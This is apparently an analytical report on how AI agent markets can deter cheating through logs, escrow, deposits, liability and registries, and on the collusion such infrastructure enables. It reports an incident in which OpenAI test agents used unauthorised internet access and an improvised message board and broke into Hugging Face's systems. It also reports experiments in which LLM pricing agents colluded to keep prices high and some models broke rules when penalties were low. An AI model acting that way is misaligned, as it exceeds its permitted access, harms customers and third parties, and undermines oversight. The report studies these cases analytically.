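If cheating gains an agent 10 and exposure brings a penalty of 40, the probability of exposure, p, must be at least 25% to deter cheating. If an exposed agent must also return the 10, 20% is enough.

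A cheat suffers the loss only if the victim notices, the logs contain the deal, someone connects the agent to its owner, and whoever judges the complaint decides correctly. If each of these independently happens 70% of the time, p is only 24% (0.7⁴), just below what is needed. At 80% each, p is 41%. The loss of 40 also assumes that later partners check the record. If only half of them do, the loss might be 20, and p would have to be 50%.

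Slow tracing also weakens deterrence. Suppose the agent can cheat once a day and tracing the first offence takes four days. By then the agent has gained 40, so it would be no worse off even if exposure were certain.

### When the record blames an honest agent

A log can also lead to false accusations, for example when a courier's scanner fails or a thief uses somebody else's key. Let f be the chance that an honest agent takes the blame for cheating in a given deal. Honesty then has an expected cost of its own, f × L, and the condition becomes

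(p − f) × L ≥ G.

If f is 5%, p has to be 30% instead of 25%. If honest agents were blamed as often as cheats, no penalty would deter cheating.

Raising the penalty is a poor substitute for accuracy. A loss of 400 would deter cheating even if p were only 7.5%, but honest agents would then lose an average of 20 per deal to false accusations, up from 2, and many would stop trading.

False accusations can also outnumber true ones when cheating is rare. Suppose agents cheat in 2% of deals, and the system flags 90% of those deals and 5% of honest ones. In 10,000 deals, it would flag 180 dishonest deals and 490 honest ones, so 73% of the accusations would be false. A registry that published every accusation without a hearing would mostly harm honest traders.

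In repeated games, false accusations also interrupt cooperation. Suppose the two manufacturers swap lots every week, with a discount factor of 0.9, and both see the same report after each swap. The report wrongly shows cheating after 5% of honest swaps, and correctly shows it 90% of the time when one agent cheats. Compared with no trade, an honest swap is worth 1 to each firm, and cheating is worth 2 to the firm whose agent cheats. With perfect reports, honest trade would be worth a discounted total of 10 to each firm.

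Suppose that after a bad report both agents keep their lots for T weeks and then start again. The value V of honest trade satisfies

V = 1 + δ(1 − f)V + δf × δᵀV.

The 1 is this week's profit, the next term covers a good report, and the last covers a false accusation followed by a break of T weeks. The table compares V with what an agent would earn by cheating once now and being honest afterwards.

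| After a bad report, both agents | Value of honest trade | Value of cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| Stop trading for good | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Stop for two weeks | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Stop for one week | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Stopping for good deters cheating far more than necessary, and errors in the reports then cost the firms almost a third of what they could have earned. A one-week break is too short to deter cheating, but a two-week break is just long enough and preserves 92% of the value.

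If both agents follow this rule, they never cheat, so each can work out that any bad report is a mistake. They still have to stop trading for two weeks, because if they forgave every report that was probably wrong, neither would lose anything by cheating. A market that relies on imperfect logs therefore has to penalise some honest agents, and the designer can only keep those penalties short and infrequent.

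### Two cases from 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show how attribution can work in practice, though neither involved agents trading with each other. In July, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from start to finish.

Hugging Face had good records of what the agents did. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, two commercial models refused to analyse the log because it contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used a model it could run itself.

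But the log didn't show whose agents they were. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that Hugging Face had not even determined which language model powered them.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company had seen early signs without connecting them. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. When OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage, those leading the response didn't know about the message board. On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of credentials led to a wider investigation.

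Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the next step from an OpenAI talk at a security conference. After the disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI too. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again because its own investigation had found Hugging Face credentials that needed revoking. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder had used them in the attack. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began.

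Neither company had identified the source from its own records. They found it because the same credentials appeared in both investigations and people at the two companies talked to each other. For ordinary deals, a transaction number in both parties' logs could link their records automatically. It would help less against an intruder, who can leave the number out or use somebody else's credentials.

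OpenAI also investigated its own systems and reported what it found. A firm that had profited from its agents' misconduct would have had good reason to keep quiet, and Hugging Face might then never have traced the logged activity to that firm. The case is therefore weak evidence that p would be high in a market with dishonest firms.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face released a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and on 30 July also had to correct what it had said about third parties. The maintainers of the test OpenAI was running had no part in OpenAI's deployment of it, and an unknown party had set up an outside system under the name of a related test. A reputation system that acted before the correction could have given an innocent party a bad record.

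The other incident involved Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed nonpublic files there. A later government review found that the agent had not accessed any sensitive personal data. Officials could name the agent's owner before they knew how serious the access was. A registry that recorded only the confirmed access would have omitted the review's finding, which was the fact most favourable to OpenAI.

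### Legal duties and standards

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

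An agent that buys memory chips would normally not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, these articles don't require signed receipts or give trading partners a right to see the logs, so they would do little to support reputation systems.

Engineers have begun work on records that several organisations could use together. In May, Kühlewind (2026) argued in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that existing logs, tracing tools and authorisation systems each capture part of what an agent does, but don't connect those parts across organisations. Kühlewind asked for an IETF session that would lead to a working group. The group would define a common record format and a way to pass a shared reference along with each request.

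The IETF declined that request on 6 July, but held the exploratory AUDIT session at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda included a talk on the difference between logging and auditing and half an hour of open discussion about the work's scope and charter. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is still an individual draft with no formal standing. Flanagan thinks that establishing liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents, but she worries that services could use the same links to track a person's activities across services.

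The US standards institute NIST is at a similarly early stage. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST's February concept paper drew around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, and that what evidence to require and when is still undecided. A finished standard would only specify what evidence an agent must leave. As Biometric Update points out, governments would still have to decide who must comply, who checks compliance and what happens to those who don't comply.

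## Traceable commitments, deposits and liability

A good log can prove that agent 4471 took the chips and never sent the connectors, but the manufacturer loses nothing unless somebody acts on that proof. Under the fifth premise, the loss must fall on someone whose choices respond to it. A firm with a bad reputation loses future business, but it can escape that loss by changing its name or leaving the market. Escrow, deposits and legal liability put money at stake in the deal itself.

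### From a promise to a contract

Suppose 4471 tells the first manufacturer's agent that it will ship the connectors tonight. How far the manufacturer's agent can rely on that promise depends on what happens if 4471 breaks it.

| Form | What stands behind it | What happens if 4471 doesn't ship |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A message | The cheated firm stops trusting 4471 |
| Traceable promise | Terms that 4471 signed and anyone can check | Other firms can find out too |
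| Enforced promise | Money or goods that 4471 can't withdraw | 4471 loses them or never receives them |
| Legal contract | An agreement that binds the manufacturer | A court or arbitrator can order the manufacturer to pay |

A signature gives the victim better proof, but agent 4471 still earns 3 by keeping its lot and only 2 by shipping it. Escrow changes those payoffs directly, even if the first manufacturer doesn't know who owns 4471. A legal contract helps only if the victim can find the owner, prove the terms and collect from the owner's assets.

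Enforcement also has to be external to the agent. Chan and colleagues point out that if a commitment depends on changing an agent's weights so that it takes a certain action, the user can avoid the commitment by shutting the agent down. Money in escrow stays there even if agent 4471 is no longer running.

Commitment devices can also help larger groups. Suppose a shared laboratory for testing components costs 20 and would be worth 3 to each of ten firms. Each firm would rather let the others pay. Under an assurance contract, the arrangement behind Kickstarter, each firm pledges 2 and pays only if all ten pledge. A firm that pledges gains 1 if the others also pledge and loses nothing if they don't.

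### One job in escrow

Agents can already pay each other through x402, which launched in May 2025. The buyer's agent signs a payment, and an intermediary carries it out on a blockchain. x402 doesn't check what the buyer receives. This hardly matters for a one-cent payment, because a disappointed buyer can go elsewhere next time.

For larger jobs, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form of escrow run by a smart contract. Suppose 4471 hires another firm's agent to translate a parts catalogue for $500.

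1. 4471 creates the job, with a description, a deadline and an evaluator who will judge the work. Nobody can change the evaluator later.
2. The two agents agree on the price, and 4471 pays $500 into the contract. From now on it can't take the money back by itself.
3. The translator submits a reference to the finished work, such as its hash.
4. The evaluator approves or rejects the work. If it approves, the contract pays the translator, minus any platform fee. If it rejects the work, the contract returns the $500 to 4471.
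5. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to 4471.

An optional extension lets agents sign each step and leave the blockchain transactions to an intermediary, as they do with x402.

The last step protects 4471 if the translator disappears, but it also means that an evaluator going offline has the same effect as an evaluator rejecting the work. The draft allows the client to be its own evaluator, so 4471 could read the translation, reject it and keep both the catalogue and the $500.

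Escrow also protects only the funds it holds. In one of the draft's examples, a client hires an agent to convert one digital currency into another. Suppose the client wants to convert $1,000 and the fee is $5. The contract holds the fee but forwards the $1,000 to the agent, which needs it for the conversion. If the agent keeps the money and never submits anything, the client gets back only the $5 fee.

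Agreements about physical goods are even harder to automate. Chan and colleagues note that smart contracts can't handle agreements about real-world conditions without a reliable digital source of information about them. A contract could hold money until a courier reports a delivery, but someone would still have to check that the package contained the right goods.

### The evaluator's decision

With escrow, 4471 no longer has to trust the translator, but both sides have to trust the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and their draft includes no way to appeal.

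Even an evaluator that takes no bribes may have the wrong incentives. In the sample code published with the draft, the evaluator can earn a percentage of the payment, but only if it approves the work. At 2%, it would earn $10 for approving the translation and nothing for rejecting it. A flat fee for either decision would remove this bias. The draft's text also requires the client to state the price it expects when it pays, but the sample code omits this safeguard. Without it, a provider could raise the price just before the payment, up to the amount the client has allowed the contract to take.

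A participant in the developers' online discussion of *ERC-8183* describes a scheme in which evaluators deposit a stake that they can lose. A partly random draw, weighted by stake, assigns evaluators to jobs, so a client can't choose a friendly one. This would make corruption harder, but someone who owned 10% of the total stake would still get their own evaluator on about one job in ten. Someone else would also have to decide that an evaluator had judged wrongly before it could lose its stake.

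For some jobs, the evaluator can be a program that checks a mathematical proof. A translation has no such proof, so developers are trying language models as judges. In the discussion of *ERC-8183*, one developer reports that three models examined a piece of work. Two confirmed it and one found the evidence insufficient, so the evaluator rejected the work under its rule.

Crapis and colleagues recommend sending job outcomes to the ERC-8004 reputation registry. This would tie feedback to paid work, a link that almost all of the registry's current records lack. But owners could buy from themselves, because the sample code lets one owner act as client, provider and evaluator. There is little practical experience with *ERC-8183* so far. In the discussion of the standard, one participant welcomed what they believed was its first use in production.

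### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit from the provider can deter cheating where escrow is not enough. The condition for penalties based on logs, (p − f) × L ≥ G, also shows how large the deposit has to be. If the deposit D is all that a cheat can lose, it must satisfy

D ≥ G/(p − f),

where G is the gain from cheating, and p and f are the chances that a cheat and an honest agent forfeit the deposit. If cheating gains 10, with p at 50% and f at 2%, the deposit must be at least 10/0.48, or about 21. Less reliable detection quickly makes deposits expensive.

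| Chance of penalising a cheat | Chance of penalising an honest agent | Deposit needed | Honest agent's expected loss per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 11.4 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 2% | 20.8 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 2% | 55.6 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 2% | 125.0 | 2.50 |

Money in escrow counts towards the amount at stake. Suppose $500 is in escrow for a translation that costs the translator $300 to do honestly, while a worthless one costs nothing. The evaluator rejects half of the worthless translations and 2% of the good ones. Honest work then earns an average of 0.98 × $500 − $300, or $190, but worthless work earns 0.5 × $500, or $250, so escrow alone doesn't deter cheating. The translator needs to have at least $300/0.48, or $625, at stake, where 0.48 is the difference between the two rejection rates. The escrow holds $500 of this, so a deposit of $125 would cover the rest. ERC-8183's basic contract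 takes no deposit from the provider, though an add-on could.

The same formula applies to evaluators. A seller who wants $14,000 for an empty box could bribe the evaluator with almost all of it. If half of bribed decisions are detected and honest evaluators never lose their stakes, each evaluator needs a stake of about $28,000.

How an evaluator combines several opinions matters more to honest agents than to cheats. Suppose three models judge independently, and each misses 30% of bad work and wrongly rejects 5% of good work. If all three have to approve, they catch 97% of bad work but reject 14% of good work. Deterring an agent that would gain 10 by cheating then requires a deposit of 12.0, and an honest agent can expect to lose 1.7 per deal. If two approvals are enough, the required deposit rises only to 12.9, and the honest agent's expected loss falls to 0.09. Models trained on similar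 data may make the same mistakes, which would make the second and third opinions less useful.

Deposits also tie up money. If faults can take three weeks to appear, a firm that makes ten deals a day has 210 deals open at any time. At $21 each, its deposits come to $4,410. If that money could earn 10% a year elsewhere, tying it up costs about 12 cents a deal. A newcomer with only $210 can make ten deals in three weeks, compared with the established firm's 210. One deposit can't cover all of a firm's open deals, because the agent could then cheat on every one and lose only $21.

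Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, suggests that agents without assets could use their reputation as collateral. This would help an agent with a long record, but a newcomer has no record to pledge, and an agent that plans to abandon its identity gives up little by pledging it. A lender could put up the deposit instead. If the deposit were forfeited, the lender would bear the loss unless it could recover the money from the agent's owner, so it would have reason to identify the owner.

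Whoever receives forfeited deposits gains from accusations. If the buyer receives the $21, it has a reason to complain about good work, which raises f and therefore the deposit that everyone needs. The market could instead pay the money to a party with no say in whether a deposit is forfeited.

### Whether penalties deter agents or their principals

The formula assumes that whoever decides whether to cheat cares about losing the deposit. Any money 4471 forfeits belongs to the manufacturer, because 4471 owns nothing.

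The manufacturer can respond by rewriting the agent's instructions, replacing the agent or choosing a different model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as procurement chatbots and found that compliance with regulations varied by 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions. If the manufacturer loses $5 for each violation that comes to light, and half of them do, switching from the least to the most compliant model would save it about $1.15 per case, assuming its cases resemble those in the test. But benchmark scores and developers' descriptions of their training didn't predict how well a model would comply, so the manufacturer would have to test models on its own work.

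A penalty on the principal is less effective when the principal couldn't have foreseen the harm. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that few legal regimes hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or control. A deposit can be stricter, since its terms may not require proof of fault. A firm that can't predict its agent's mistakes can still reduce their cost by limiting the size of the agent's orders. A deposit also works when a company has no other assets, because the company pays it before the deal.

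Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties can influence AI agents directly. An agent needs only to learn that a penalty would get in the way of its goal, even if it doesn't respect the law and never encountered that penalty in training. If the manufacturer tells 4471 to maximise profit, 4471 should treat the possible loss of $21 like any other cost. They support this with an interactive simulation that lets readers change legal incentives and see how language models respond. The simulation can show that models can take penalties into account, but it is weak evidence that they will do so reliably in real deals.

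Okamoto and colleagues found, however, that stating a penalty can turn a legal duty into a cost–benefit calculation that favours breaking the rule. Suppose a violation saves $50 and carries a 10% chance of a $100 fine. The expected fine is only $10, so an agent that calculates it will break the rule, though it might have obeyed if no penalty had been stated. Some of the models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded, while others broke it when the penalty was low or the rule didn't sound like a command. A deposit well below G/(p − f) could therefore do more harm than no deposit if the agent knows its size.

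The main objection to direct deterrence, made in *Governing AI Agents*, is that AI agents don't by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Losing reputation wouldn't deter an agent that is insensitive to it either. Arbel and colleagues make the good point in reply that losing money still sets back an agent that needs it for some other goal. This doesn't apply to an instance that will shut down after the deal, or to a misaligned agent that achieves its whole aim by cheating once, because a later loss wouldn't interfere with either agent's plans.

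Such agents need measures that work regardless of their goals. Escrow keeps the payment out of reach, and a credential with a low spending limit caps what the agent can commit its principal to pay. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible sanctions against agents that break the law, including disabling or deregistering them, confiscating their assets and modifying them, though it warns that these would be difficult to design. Disabling an agent prevents it from cheating the next buyer, even if the threat of being disabled deterred no one. The paper also discusses agents designed to accept legal rules as binding, which would comply without sanctions. However, a stranger dealing with 4471 could not easily confirm that the manufacturer had designed it this way.

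Xu agrees that nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine an agent, but proposes instead agents that don't depend on any human sponsor, with smart contracts serving as agreement, escrow and court. This removes the principal, the party most likely to respond to a penalty. Such an agent would be safe to deal with only where escrow or a deposit covered the possible loss.

### What the law already provides

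Much of the law needed for agents to make contracts already exists in the United States. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers contracts that electronic agents form with each other, even if no person reviewed the terms. A federal law, E-SIGN, gives legal effect to electronic signatures. The law professor David Hoffman argues that refusing to enforce contracts formed by electronic agents would mean claiming that 49 state legislatures were wrong (Hoffman, 2026). The United Nations' trade law commission published a model law on automated contracting in 2024, but it has no legal force until a country adopts it.

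The legal outcome is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose 4471 has a limit of $20,000 and orders chips for $30,000. If a human employee did this, the result could depend on what the employer had led the seller to believe, and a credential showing the limit would count against the seller. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an article by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reported that courts had yet to apply these principles to autonomous AI systems. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) adds that computer scientists have paid too little attention to third parties such as this seller, who are central to the law of agency.

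Finding the responsible owner is a separate problem. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that even private institutions such as credit rating agencies depend on legally defined identities, and that AI agents have no equivalent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal for tiered registration, modelled on company law. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and how autonomously it operates. In return, the deployer would receive legal protections as an incentive to register. *Law at the Speed of AI* itself proposes linking each agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define the agent's authority.

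The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to register, but neither this requirement nor the Act's logging rules would normally cover a purchasing agent.

Another option is legal personhood, which would let people sue the agent itself. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares this to the emergence of the corporation. People who won a lawsuit could collect only what the agent owned, so the law would probably have to require agents to hold minimum capital, much like a deposit.

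### Proving the terms and settling disputes

Two agents may agree on a price and later disagree about what it included. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard launched in June 2026, is meant to preserve the terms. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the buyer's agent retrieves the terms before it pays and checks them against a hash the seller quoted. The payment record includes the hash, and both sides keep a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recalculate the hash from its copy to show which terms applied.

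A sample file in the Legal Context Protocol's draft documentation also names the governing jurisdiction, a method for resolving disputes and an address for returns. The association, which runs the standard with the company Integra Ledger, says the standard makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. The association sells arbitration services, so it stands to gain if agents' contracts name an arbitrator.

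Proof has little value when a claim costs more to pursue than it is worth. Suppose the first manufacturer has a 60% chance of winning back $14,000 and would have to spend $10,000 on legal fees that it couldn't recover. The claim is worth $8,400 on average, so the firm would drop it, and a cheat who knew this would have little to fear from the courts.

Cheaper arbitration could change that. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes an American Arbitration Association system that summarises the case and drafts a decision for review. It was first designed for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that human arbitrators make the final decisions, and that nobody has settled how much automation federal arbitration law allows.

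An arbitrator who has the exact words of an agreement may still find them ambiguous. Hoffman's *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* considers whether the reasoning that the two agents wrote down while negotiating could then serve as evidence. Both firms would need to have kept that text, and it may not show what actually led a model to accept a term.

### Reversals and insurance

A buyer who can reverse a payment may not need a court. Credit cards allow this through chargebacks, and US federal law lets consumers dispute fraudulent charges. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the merchant bears the loss unless it can show that the cardholder authorised the payment. Merchants have no generally accepted way to show this when an agent pays, so they may block agents' payments as suspicious. A signed credential like 4471's could supply the proof if banks and card networks agreed to accept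 it.

Easy reversals can also make principals careless. Suppose one in ten of 4471's orders contains a mistake that costs the manufacturer $50, and an employee could prevent these mistakes by checking every order, at $3 per order. Checking saves an average of $5 per order, so it is worthwhile. If the manufacturer could reverse bad orders and recover $40 each time, checking would save it only $1 per order, and it would stop checking. The sellers would then bear the other $4 per order.

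Chan and colleagues suggest using insurance terms to address this problem. Users might have to pay a premium and part of each loss to get access to reversals. In the example, the manufacturer would start checking again if it had to bear at least the first $30 of each mistake. Insurers could base premiums on records of how often human supervisors reject an agent's actions, so that a firm with an unreliable agent paid more before any harm occurred. If everyone paid the same premium, careful firms would subsidise careless ones, and insurance would weaken deterrence.

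| Arrangement | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US electronic contract laws | Recognise contracts that software agents form | In force |
| UN model law on automated contracting | Gives countries a template | Published in 2024; binding only where adopted |
| Card chargebacks | Reverse disputed payments | In force; proof that an agent had authority is unsettled |
| x402 | Pays for online services on request | In use since 2025 |
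| ERC-8183 | Holds payment until an evaluator decides | Draft standard with early deployments |
| Legal Context Protocol | Proves which terms applied | Voluntary standard, launched in 2026 |
| Tiered registration of agents | Identifies the responsible deployer | Academic proposal |
| Legal personhood for agents | Lets people sue an agent | Proposal |
| Insurance linked to reversals | Shares the cost of agents' mistakes | Research proposal |

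## Collusion, exclusion and surveillance as costs of the infrastructure

When two firms' agents swap lots honestly, both firms gain and nobody else loses. But firms can also cooperate at their customers' expense, and this is easier when their agents can recognise one another, see what each has done and punish any that stops cooperating.

### The same condition for honest trade and price-fixing

Suppose two firms' agents sell identical boxes of connectors, and each box costs $10 to make. Customers buy 200 boxes a week from the cheaper seller, or 100 from each if the prices are equal. Each agent can charge $12 or $13 a box. The table shows the two firms' weekly profits.

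| | Second agent charges $13 | Second agent charges $12 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent charges $13 | $300, $300 | $0, $400 |
| First agent charges $12 | $400, $0 | $200, $200 |

The sellers face another prisoner's dilemma, in which charging $12 is defection. If both follow grim trigger, they can charge $13 indefinitely when the discount factor δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as in the weekly swap. Customers then pay an extra $200 a week.

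Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, work out how this threshold changes when a seller may not notice that its rival has cut its price. Let C be a seller's profit when both charge the high price, N its profit when both charge the low one, and D its profit from undercutting. If the rival notices a price cut with probability ρ, collusion lasts only if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

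In the connector example, the threshold simplifies to 1/(1 + ρ). It is 0.67 if a rival notices half of all price cuts and 0.5 if the rival notices every cut. The same formula applies to the weekly swap if ρ is the chance that a firm finds out its partner has cheated. A registry that publishes everything agents do would therefore help honest traders and price-fixers equally.

### Collusion in experiments

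In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating. The programs needed long training by trial and error, which made it doubtful that the result would hold in real markets.

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, but they couldn't exchange messages. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. Both led to prices above the competitive level, which is what sellers would charge if each considered only the current round. The instruction that stressed profit and didn't mention undercutting brought total profits close to those of a monopoly.

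Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. When Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars, the agent set a higher price. They report in an August 2026 revision that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

Keppo and colleagues tested how easily such collusion breaks down, mostly with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

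| Two sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both value future profits | 22% |
| One values only current profits | 10% |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One uses a smaller model | 21% |

Markets with three, four and five sellers ended with prices of about $2.00, $1.63 and $1.51. The five sellers' prices never settled, but they were still about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers, which would be about $1.31 by Keppo and colleagues' demand formula. Keppo and colleagues report a gap of only 3% because they compare all three markets with the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47.

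Collusion was stronger in a smaller test with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, exceeding the monopoly price. When one of them couldn't see its rival's past prices, prices were still 42% above the competitive level. An instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down close to cost, but a firm that profits from collusion has no reason to give that instruction, and outsiders can't easily check whether it did.

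Agents can collude in other ways too. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could message each other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents selling several products divided the market between them. A registry that checked only for matching prices could miss this kind of market division.

All of these markets were simulations, but there is some field evidence from older pricing software. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose only once all local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing.

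### Showing deliveries without showing prices

A registry could try to help honest traders without helping cartels by recording whether sellers deliver but not what they charge. A buyer deciding whether to trust a seller needs to know whether it shipped its last 200 orders, and the prices of those orders matter much less.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the information agents see has a large effect on prices. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices kept prices high, even when customers always bought from the cheaper seller. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and revised their pricing every 25 rounds, moved their prices towards the competitive level.

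The researchers also changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most, but they ran each version only five times, with widely varying results, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. In some mixed markets, both prices stayed above cost even though one seller could not see its rival's prices. The agent that could see them kept its own price high, and the other learned from its own sales how much it could charge while staying just below that price.

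Buyers have to compare current offers, so a market can't hide advertised prices. But it can keep individual discounts private, which makes it harder for a cartel to catch members that secretly undercut it. The registry could let a buyer look up one seller's deliveries instead of publishing every deal. A rival posing as a buyer would then learn only about deliveries.

A market that has to publish the prices of past deals could delay publication. If rivals learn of a discount only after k weeks, the seller that offered it earns an extra $100 in each of those weeks. Charging $13 then remains an equilibrium only if δᵏ ≥ 1/2. The minimum δ is 0.50 with a one-week delay, 0.84 with four weeks and 0.95 with thirteen. Delaying reports of failed deliveries would protect cheats in the same way, so the delay should apply only to prices.

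Payment-based ratings such as Anduin's conflict with this approach because they need a record of how much each buyer paid each seller. If that record is on a public blockchain, the seller's rivals can read it too.

The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted one form of information sharing, the use of competitors' nonpublic data. Keppo and colleagues see their result on hidden prices as support for such measures. But the sellers in these pricing experiments couldn't cheat their customers, so the experiments can't show whether a registry could keep sellers from cheating on deliveries without also raising prices.

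### Keeping new sellers out

A new competitor can also break up a cartel. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three remedies on two sellers that used DeepSeek-V3.1. In the table, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Price level |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| A warning about market monitoring | 0.24 |
| A deduction from profits that grows with overcharging | 0.08 |
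| A third seller that picks random prices near the old competitive level | −0.37 |

The third seller had the largest effect, although it wasn't trying to undercut anyone. The deduction worked even though the agents saw only their reduced profits and didn't know how the regulator calculated it. Garra ran each condition only seven times, with one model. The figures come from runs using an instruction that had led to high prices; with another instruction, prices were already below the competitive level.

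A registry that makes buyers wary of newcomers can therefore protect high prices. Suppose a third firm would sell connectors for $12, but buyers refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a 20-week record. If the two established firms charge $13 during those 20 weeks, each earns an extra $2,000 and their customers pay an extra $4,000. Both firms have an incentive to argue that safety requires a long probation.

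Escrow would let buyers deal with the newcomer immediately, since it protects their money whatever the seller's record. The newcomer would still need enough cash to fill an order before receiving payment, so escrow reduces the advantage of agents with wealthy principals but doesn't remove it.

Poor identity checks can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Biometric Update reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days. Better identification would have allowed a narrower restriction, but it would also have required Anthropic to collect its users' nationalities.

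### Appeals and forgiveness

Appeals can remove many false accusations without weakening deterrence much. In the earlier example, a system flagged 180 dishonest deals and 490 honest ones. Suppose every accused agent appeals, and the reviewer clears 80% of the honest deals but also 10% of the dishonest ones. That leaves 162 true accusations and 98 false ones, so the share of false accusations falls from 73% to 38%.

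A cheating agent's chance of being penalized falls from 90% to 81%, and an honest agent's falls from 5% to 1%. The penalty needed to deter an agent that would gain 10 by cheating rises slightly, from 11.8 to 12.5, but an honest agent's expected loss per deal falls from 0.59 to 0.13.

Appeals must be cheap. If an appeal costs $30, a small trader accused over a $20 order may accept an undeserved bad record instead. The registry could charge a fee and refund it to those who win.

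Someone also has to decide how to treat the agent while a complaint is under review. If complaints count immediately, a rival can take away the agent's business by complaining, but if they don't count until the reviewer decides, a cheat can find more victims. A compromise would let the agent continue to trade, but only through escrow.

Even a justified complaint should probably expire. An agent that can never recover its reputation has little reason to keep its identity or behave well under it. Permanent exclusion also prevents trade with agents that the reviewer should have cleared.

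Readmitting excluded agents can also do harm. In the swap, a firm gains 1 from an honest partner and loses 1 to a dishonest one, so readmitting a group of excluded agents benefits their partners only if more than half of the group will now be honest. If each readmitted agent had to post a deposit that covered 80% of its victim's loss, it would be enough for more than one in six to be honest. However, forgiving everyone immediately would remove the penalty for cheating, so exclusion has to last long enough to deter it.

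Excluding an agent for longer than newcomers must wait for business works only if the registry can connect a new identity to the excluded agent's owner. Suppose new identities wait four rounds. If a registry that can't make this connection excludes an agent for ten rounds, the owner will do better to register a new one, whether or not the complaint was true. The registry should also hide the date on which a complaint expires. Otherwise it could cause the problem in Wolitzky's lending example, where lenders treated borrowers as safe when their defaults were about to expire.

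### What linked records reveal about people

To connect a new identity to an old owner, someone has to keep information about that owner. This is a greater concern for individuals than for firms, because people may soon use agents for private matters as well as purchases.

Flanagan points out that an agent's activity can show what a person was trying to achieve, under what constraints, and which decisions they were willing to delegate. Browsing records might show that someone visited several airline websites, while an agent's instructions might show that they needed a cheap flight to a job interview, had a medical condition that limited which flights they could take, and didn't want their employer to find out. The airline needs only some of this information, but anyone who could link the agent's dealings with the airline, a clinic and a recruiter might piece together the rest.

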